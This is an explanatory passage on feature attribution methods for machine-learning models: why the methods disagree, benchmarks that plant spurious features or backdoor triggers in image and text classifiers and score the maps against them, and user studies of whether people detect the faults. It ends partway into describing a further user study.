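# Testing whether attribution maps help people find spurious features, backdoors and bugs in AI models

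## Attribution maps, why they disagree, and what it means to test them on a task

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to it. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the fields of a loan application. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map, or map for short.

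People can use these maps to check whether a model works for the right reasons. An X-ray classifier may do well on its test images and still depend on a tag that one hospital puts in the corner of its films. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Models can also carry trojans, or backdoors, which are implanted so that a particular trigger in the input causes a wrong output chosen by whoever implanted them. Other bugs are more ordinary, such as mislabelled training data or broken weights. A good map ought to lead a person to the fault. But dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give the same parts of an input different scores for the same prediction. One way to judge the methods is to plant a fault and test whether their scores help people find it.

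### Seven ways to score an input

The simplest method is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the class score S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ. A large value means a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a lot.

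Gradient maps tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates sharply with changes to the image that are too small for a person to see. Their method averages the gradient maps of multiple copies of the image, each with different random noise added. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies.

Gradients have a second weakness, saturation. Once a feature has pushed the score as high as it will go, the derivative falls to zero, even though the feature did the work. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gets round this by comparing the actual input x with a reference input x′ that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradient along the way:

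(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

SHAP also measures each feature's effect against a reference, usually a whole distribution of inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. When features interact, these effects depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so a feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders. KernelSHAP estimates these values by regression.

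LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It removes random sets of words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

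Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, whose later layers produce a stack of small grids A¹, A², … that respond to visual patterns at different places in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's cells. It then adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, which gives max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time.

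*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any unit that was inactive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative value on the way back. The maps are sharp and detailed, but in a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps for "cat" and "dog" almost identical.

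### One prediction, two scores

A disagreement is easy to produce by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0. Integrated Gradients with reference input 0 instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which credits x with the entire output.

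Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures whether a tiny change in x would change the output, and here it would not. Integrated Gradients measures how much of the difference between f(0) and f(2) is due to x, which is all of it, since x is the only input. Sundararajan and colleagues count the gradient's zero as a failure because it breaks a rule they call sensitivity. Under this rule, if an input differs from a reference input in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. But applying the rule assumes that attribution should explain the difference from a reference input rather than the effect of a tiny change.

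The same prediction yields still other scores once the settings change.

| Method and setting | Score of x at x = 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Would a tiny change in x change the output? |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | about 0.16 | How steep is f on average around x = 2? |
| Integrated Gradients, reference input 0 | 1 | How much of f(2) − f(0) is due to x? |
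| Integrated Gradients, reference input 1 | 0 | How much of f(2) − f(1) is due to x? |
| SHAP, reference distribution half 0 and half 2 | 0.5 | How far does knowing x move the prediction from its average? |

Two methods can also disagree when they use the same reference input. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with both references at 0. Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from the reference to the input, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is switched on, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

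### Is one of them wrong?

One view of such conflicts, the error view, is that when two attributions of the same prediction conflict, at least one is wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) reason this way in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* when they suggest that for complex models the methods may be producing "differently false explanations". The phrase implies that a true explanation exists. One data scientist they interviewed had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and felt able to trust the prediction only given the first.

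One view is that conflicting attributions can all be right because they are answers to different questions about the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂. With (1, 0) as the reference, it assigns all the credit to x₂, since only x₂ has changed. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share settings, including the reference input, the path and the way of altering the input, and that it otherwise reflects the difference in settings.

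For the small functions above, the maps disagree because they answer different questions. But some maps reveal little about what a model has learned, because they hardly depend on its weights. Sarpong and Commey also report an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that Guided Backpropagation produced much the same maps as before.

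The view also helps little in practice unless people know which question they are asking. Someone checking an X-ray classifier wants to know whether it depends on the hospital tag. If the classifier's score has saturated, the gradient at the tag may be close to zero even if the classifier depends on the tag. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, but it will mislead this person into thinking that the classifier does not depend on the tag.

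### How common disagreement is, and what agreement is worth

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met some form of disagreement. They considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable between methods. The sample is small and made up of heavy users, so it shows that the problem is familiar to such people but not how often it occurs across predictions.

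The same researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed on tables, text and images. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 is identical order, 0 is no relation). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On a data set of criminal defendants with seven features each, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature. This pattern roughly follows from the formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad both measure slope near the input, while the other two measure something closer to a contribution.

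A majority vote among attribution methods is not a reliable way to settle a dispute, because methods that share a formula can all miss the same features. Integrated Gradients with a black reference input and gradient × input both multiply by zero at a pure black pixel, so both score it zero whatever the model does. Smilkov and colleagues point out that maps multiplied by the image in this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background. If an X-ray classifier depended on a black mark in the corner, both methods would miss it. Agreement also cannot identify the model, because different models can have the same attributions. The constant function g(x) = 1 has gradient 0 at x = 2, just like f, and researchers have proved more general results of this kind.

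In a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their work and described how they handled them. Seven used rules of thumb (such as a favourite method), five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

### Judging a map by what it helps someone do

Attribution maps are hard to test partly because a strange-looking map has two possible causes. If the map for "boat" highlights the water, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier recognises boats by water. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to score against, so they inspected maps by eye and preferred those that stayed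 on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues measured, among other things, whether the highlighted region matched a box that people had drawn around the object. Both approaches favour maps that highlight where a person would look, which is the wrong place when the model relies on a spurious feature.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible evaluations into three levels:

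- **No people.** A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation. This is cheap, and they recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or explanation, or where a method is too immature to try on people.
- **People on simplified tasks.** Lay participants do something that keeps the essence of the real job. They might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or choose the better of two explanations.
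- **Experts on real tasks.** Doctors make diagnoses with the system, for example, and the researchers measure whether they do better. This costs the most and gives the most direct evidence.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, so that simple tasks capture what matters in real ones and methods that score well on a formula also work well in use. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds. A map can be highly faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and still not help the person looking at it.

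A downstream test scores an explanation by success at a further task with a known answer. It can be run at any of the three levels, and for finding faults in models it needs four things, the first of which is a known defect. Researchers might train an X-ray classifier on images in which a tag always accompanies pneumonia, and then confirm that adding the tag to a healthy patient's image changes the prediction. Planting the tag in the data is not enough, because the model might not have learned to use it. Once they have confirmed that the prediction depends on the tag, a map that leaves it out has missed a feature the model uses.

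The experimenter then chooses a task whose answer depends on the defect, such as deciding whether the model is fit for use or naming what is wrong with it. The task determines what people need to learn from the map. One method may be better for finding out whether the model depends on a tag, and another for finding out whether a slightly fainter tag would change the output.

The test also needs a control group that sees the same images and predictions but no explanation, because people can often spot a fault from the predictions alone. For example, the paper that introduced LIME describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A participant who notices that every image classified as a wolf contains snow may not need a map to find the fault. Without a control group, a study could wrongly attribute that discovery to the map.

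Last, the test needs a score fixed in advance, such as the share of participants who reject the faulty model. The score should count false alarms as well as detections, because otherwise a map that made people suspicious of every model would score highest. Measuring false alarms requires including some sound models in the test.

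## Planting a spurious feature and scoring the maps against it

The simplest downstream tests have no human participants. A researcher plants a spurious feature at a known location in the images, then uses a formula to score how closely each map matches that location.

The usual alternative is to delete the highest-scoring parts of an input and measure how far the model's output falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong with a model that detects security flaws in code. Deleting the 20% of words that the gradient scored highest cut the model's confidence from 100% to 28%. Integrated Gradients picked very different words, and deleting those had the same effect. Deleting a random 20% cut confidence even further, to 12%. Code with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output can fall sharply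 whichever words are deleted. A planted feature avoids this problem because the researcher already knows which part of the input the map should highlight.

### Contaminate, train, verify, compare

The details vary between studies, but a full test has five steps:

1. Change the training data so that the feature goes with one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty.
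2. Train a model on the changed data and another on the original data.
3. Add the tag to test images that lack it, and count how often the first model's prediction changes.
4. Compute a map of each test image with each attribution method.
5. Compare the maps with a mask, which is an image that is white where the feature lies and black everywhere else.

A spurious feature is only one kind of bug. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by where they enter. Data contamination is a fault in the training inputs or their labels, such as a spurious feature or a mislabelled image. Model contamination is a fault in the parameters, as when a programming error resets some weights to random values. Test-time contamination is a fault in the input the model receives in use, such as an image of a kind it never trained on or one prepared differently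 from the training images. A method may expose one kind of bug and miss another, so each kind needs its own test.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) quantified the third step in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their spurious score is the share of images that the model moves to the feature's class when the feature is added, counting only images that lacked the feature and that the model had not already assigned to that class.

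Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and the researcher pastes a tag on all of them. If 180 predictions change to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90, and Adebayo and colleagues would call the model spurious because it scores above 0.85. If only 12 change, the score is 0.06. They call a model normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. If 80 change, the score is 0.40 and the model falls into neither group, so the test leaves out models that depend moderately on a feature.

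### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

For the 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the birds from the dogs. When they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it classified 97% as the animal that had appeared with that background, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then tested whether maps from 15 attribution methods would highlight the backgrounds.

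They compared maps and masks with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which measures how alike two images look. It slides a small window over both images and calculates, at each position,

(2μₘμₖ + c₁)(2σₘₖ + c₂) / ((μₘ² + μₖ² + c₁)(σₘ² + σₖ² + c₂))

Here μₘ and μₖ are the average brightness of the map and the mask inside the window, σₘ² and σₖ² are their variances, σₘₖ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The SSIM is the average over all window positions. Identical images score 1, and a map of random noise scored almost 0 in this test. The formula also gives 1 wherever both images are black, so an all-black map would score close to 1 against a mask that is black except for a small tag. A high SSIM therefore does not always mean that the map highlights the feature.

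Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps against two masks. The strict mask gives full weight to the whole background and none to the animal. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed mask, and the researchers concluded that the maps identify the spurious background. They reported similar evidence from the strict mask, but two methods scored under 0.1 on it.

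| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of an image, while SmoothGrad takes their average. SmoothGrad Squared squares SmoothGrad's scores. VarGrad and SmoothGrad Squared ranked lowest on the strict mask and highest on the relaxed one. The relaxed mask contains the method's own output, so the score largely measures whether a method maps the background the same way with and without the animal. A method that highlighted the edges of the bamboo regardless of what the network had learned would score well.

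The strict mask has the opposite fault. It gives high scores only to maps with an evenly bright background, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad Squared use variances and squares, which concentrate the score in a few pixels and leave the rest dark. A network might also recognise a bamboo forest by a few stems. The low scores therefore do not prove that these two methods missed the background, nor do high scores on the relaxed mask prove that the other methods found it.

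### Forcing the model to use the feature

Both masks are also valid only if the network ignores the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found it accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. The 97% result shows that the background is enough for the network, but the network may use the animal as well. If it does, a map that highlights a beak is correct but gets a lower score for it.

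Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier benchmark. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found some methods more likely than others to credit unimportant features. In part of their benchmark, attributions for a scene classifier are supposed to credit an object that always appears in one kind of scene. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model could classify the images from the scene alone.

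They solved this by making every other clue useless. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and kept each photograph's label with probability r, swapping it otherwise. A model using only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. In their main test, r = 0.5, so the labels are random and the birds carry no information about them. They then altered every photograph in one of the new classes with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A model that reaches 95% accuracy on a reasonably large test set is almost certainly using the alteration.

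They scored each map by the share of its total attribution that fell inside the altered region:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, however small the region. Of 100 models, 70 passed the accuracy check. The methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there.

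The region that counts as correct must be defined carefully, because a model can also rely on a feature's absence. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom, the model may recognise the second class by its bare top edge. A map that highlights the bare edge would then be correct, so Zhou and colleagues count both edges for every image.

Models can also combine several parts of an image. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) made small black images in which a letter, a large box and a small box could each be present or absent, in random positions. Under one labelling rule, an image was positive only if both boxes were present, and the letter was irrelevant. Under another, the large box decided the label when the small box was present, and the letter decided it otherwise. They trained a network on each rule and checked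 it on new images of every combination of objects, so they knew which objects each prediction depended on.

They scored ten methods by intersection over union, the area shared by the highlighted region and the correct objects divided by the total area they cover. They counted any score above 0.5 as correct. When the rule involved a single object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed in some cases. When it involved several, no method averaged above 0.5, and maps of networks that followed different rules looked alike. A hospital tag that a model uses only when the lungs are hard to read would be a spurious feature of this harder kind, since the rule involves both the tag and the lungs. Adding irrelevant objects to an image tended to lower the scores, even though the rule stayed the same.

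Results for images may not carry over to text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted words as spurious features in text classifiers and tested several versions of four popular methods. Some versions that earlier work had judged inferior were better at finding the words than the versions it had recommended. Which method worked best depended on the task, the data set and the kind of feature. A method that does well on hospital tags in images therefore needs a new test before anyone relies on it for text.

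### Tags, stripes and blur

A map that highlights a tag is useful only if it would have left the tag dark in a model that ignores it. The 2022 test by Adebayo and colleagues checks this. They trained models to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to identify ten breeds of dog. The planted features were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They computed maps with four methods and used SSIM for these comparisons:

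- **Known feature:** a spurious model's map of an image with the feature, against the mask. A high score is good.
- **Unknown feature:** a spurious model's map of an image without the feature, against a normal model's map of the same image. This imitates a person who does not know about the tag and happens to look at untagged images. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's maps then look like a sound model's.
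- **False alarm:** a normal model's map of an image with the feature, against the mask. A high score is bad. A second version compares the normal model's map with the spurious model's.

The scores for the tag were as follows.

| Images and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
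| Hands, unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Knees, known feature | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, false alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Knees, unknown feature | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, known feature | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, unknown feature | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The known-feature scores are less impressive when compared with the false alarms. On the dog photographs, gradient maps of models that ignored the tag matched the mask slightly better than gradient maps of models that depended on it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-feature scores and the most false alarms, as expected, since its maps hardly depend on the model's weights.

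Blur was harder to find, with known-feature scores of 0.13 to 0.35. These scores suggest that the maps missed the blur even in images that contained it. However, an appendix table for the blurred hand X-rays lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 to the ground truth for what seems to be the same comparison, which makes this result less certain.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a spurious feature that the user does not already know about. The unknown-feature scores support this only weakly. On the paper's scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so their maps of the faulty and sound models looked rather different even with no tag in the image. By the logic of the measure, that difference should count as a warning. Only Guided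 Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps similar enough to fit the conclusion.

Interpreting a score of 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are when only their random starting weights differ. If that figure is also about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the tag. None of the paper's measures includes this comparison. The same score can also mean different things for different kinds of image. In the 2020 paper, a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits produced gradient maps of the same clothing pictures with an SSIM of 0.70, although the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.001.

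The conclusion may still be right. A person checking a model rarely has a fault-free copy to compare it with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight one. The paper's user study gives better support: participants who did not know what to look for did not conclusively reject the faulty models.

### Do maps just follow whatever stands out?

The false alarms may arise because tags are bright and have sharp edges, and maps may highlight such things whatever the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In a second version, it appeared on half of each, which made it useless for prediction. A third version had no watermarks. The researchers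 trained 25 networks on each version and computed maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP.

The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The maps hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one. Whether the image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training explained 2% to 3%. Attribution to the watermark was highest in the networks trained without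 any watermarks.

An edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a network at all, produced similar pictures. The researchers also reversed how the software stored brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs were unchanged and the retrained networks were about as accurate, but gradient-based SHAP and one other method now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups. It tends to give more attribution to pixels whose values differ greatly from those in its reference input, and the common all-zero reference input is black under the original encoding and white under the reversed one. Some of the apparent preference for bright objects therefore comes from the choice of reference input.

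The results support a narrower claim than Clark and colleagues' inference that the maps depend mainly on how the image looks and little on the network. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the images in each class had one. The watermark was therefore changing their outputs, so a map that highlights it is not simply wrong. A network trained on useless watermarks may also need those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it, as the researchers note. The networks that had learned the spurious feature still relied largely on the animals, with an AUROC of 0.86 when there were no watermarks, so one would expect their maps to differ less than those of models that passed the 0.85 threshold.

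The experiment shows that a bright watermark on a map is poor evidence that the model learned to associate the watermark with a class, since the map looks much the same if the model did not. The experiment covered only one type of network and each method's default settings, and it left out LIME, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. However, the false alarms in the 2022 test suggest that the gradient has the same problem.

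One way around the problem is to keep the image fixed and change the model, so that the image's appearance can't explain a change in the map. He and colleagues stamp a trigger on an image and follow a network as it gradually learns to respond to the trigger. At each stage they record the network's confidence in the trigger's class and the share of the trigger that the map covers. If the attribution method is faithful, coverage should rise with confidence. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for the gradient and 0.61 for LIME.

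### Pooling maps over a data set

A defender of attribution maps could reply that all these tests score one image at a time, while a spurious feature is a pattern across many images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made maps for many images using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. They then grouped similar maps with a clustering algorithm, so that a person could look at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. Their best-known find was a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

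Pooling maps does not by itself remove the problem of salience. Clark and colleagues used the same settings for layer-wise relevance propagation and extracted the strongest common pattern from all the maps of watermarked images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every group of networks, including those for which the watermark had been useless. Lapuschkin and colleagues were right that the watermark was associated with horses, but the map alone may not have been good evidence of that.

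Clustering also depends on position. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark that appears in different corners of different images would probably end up in several clusters. They group by meaning instead, using a separate model to divide each image into named segments, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", and averaging the attribution in each segment over all the images.

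Hinns and Martens tried this on classifiers of horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out among the 12 segments once about 15% of the zebra training pictures carried one. Accuracy was a weaker signal. Even at 25%, adding watermarks to the test images changed it by only 3.6 percentage points. Since every classifier was given the same test images, salience cannot explain why the watermark rose in the ranking as it became more common in training. Someone with only one classifier cannot make that comparison, and would also have to think of including "watermark" in the list of segments, as Hinns and Martens did.

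*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which scores a classifier by comparing its attribution maps with those of two other models. Suppose a hospital suspects that its chest X-ray classifier relies on signs of the patient's sex. OSCAR compares it with a second classifier trained on data balanced by sex and a third model trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution in every map, and takes each region's median rank for each model. It then calculates how closely the classifier's ranking matches the sex predictor's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain. That adjustment should also remove much of the effect of regions that stand out in every map.

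When almost every patient with fluid around the lungs in the training data was of one sex and almost every patient without it was of the other, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the division into regions. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the data more balanced. In a similar test on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the suspected clue, it fell from about 0.9 to below zero. The correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, although single maps are known to vary.

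OSCAR can be used even when people cannot see the feature, but someone must name the suspected attribute, label the data for it and train a balanced model. The images must also line up, so that a region means the same thing in each. Anyone with labels for the attribute could instead check the classifier's accuracy for each group. In these experiments that check already exposed the problem, and the maps added only the feature's location.

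Achara and colleagues tested whether locating the suspect regions was useful by turning down the classifier's response to them and turning up its response to the other regions. On the face photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 21% to 75% with one network and from 17% to 38% with another. When they shifted the region scores to the wrong places, that group's accuracy averaged 21% and 27%. On the chest X-rays, the correct regions helped little. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other.

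## User studies: deciding whether to trust a model that relies on a spurious feature

User studies test whether people can use attribution maps to work out what a model relies on and whether that makes it unfit for use. Someone checking a real model has only the images, the predictions and the map, without the mask that researchers use to score maps by formula. Results range from no better than guessing to a large improvement, partly because the studies set different tasks and used different baselines.

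### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small study with their wolf and husky classifier. They had trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. Its predictions on 60 more photographs confirmed that it relied on snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

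| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a clearly positive result, but LIME may not explain all of it. The study had no separate control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow unaided, and others might have done so on a second look, especially since being asked again could suggest that they had missed something. A second look alone seems unlikely to account for the rise from 12 to 25, but the study didn't measure how much it contributed. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, so trust might have fallen partly because they would be suspicious of any model shown with explanations.

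Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no training in machine learning, this time using two text classifiers that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on accidental clues such as header information and authors' names. It was 94.0% accurate on the standard test posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. The researchers trained the other after removing many of those clues, and it scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They chose well with both types of explanation tested, LIME and a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, but did better with LIME. Again, the study had no group that chose without explanations. The researchers instead compared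 the workers' choices with standard test accuracy, which would have favoured the wrong classifier.

In a further experiment, workers read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process with new workers. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier in total, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages. So people who knew nothing about machine learning could help repair a model that relied on spurious features. This is easier with text than with images, because a highlighted word identifies the feature, whereas someone looking at a highlighted patch of an image must work out whether its colour, its texture or something else matters.

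### Caption or picture?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) report a much less encouraging result in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a different version of the data. In one version the caption always named the object. In the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words.

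The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions and concluded that it relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even the one trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture.

Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then looked at maps from either the network with perfectly reliable captions or the one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated, on a ten-point scale, how important the picture was to the model and how important the caption was. Workers also rated their confidence.

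Workers using the maps identified the more important clue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two clues or rated the wrong one higher. For instance, with the network trained on reliable captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more for cabs. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

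The maps could have influenced people even though the average was 52%, because misleading maps can cancel out helpful ones. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right clue, the other did not. Someone who consulted both would therefore have seen two conflicting maps, with no way to tell which one gave the right impression.

The workers had a harder task than the students who looked for snow. A map could highlight both the caption and the picture, and the workers had to decide whether a small bright caption outweighed a large, fainter animal or car. The objection that Zhou and colleagues raised against other benchmarks also applies to the answer key. A network that doesn't need the caption may still use it, so some answers counted as wrong may have been partly right.

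Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced an alternative to attribution maps called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity on those images from its activity on others, then measures how the class score changes when that activity moves toward the concept. The TCAV scores closely matched the researchers' evidence about captions and pictures. However, the workers saw only maps, so the experiment did not test whether people would have done better with TCAV.

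### Would you sell this model?

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning.

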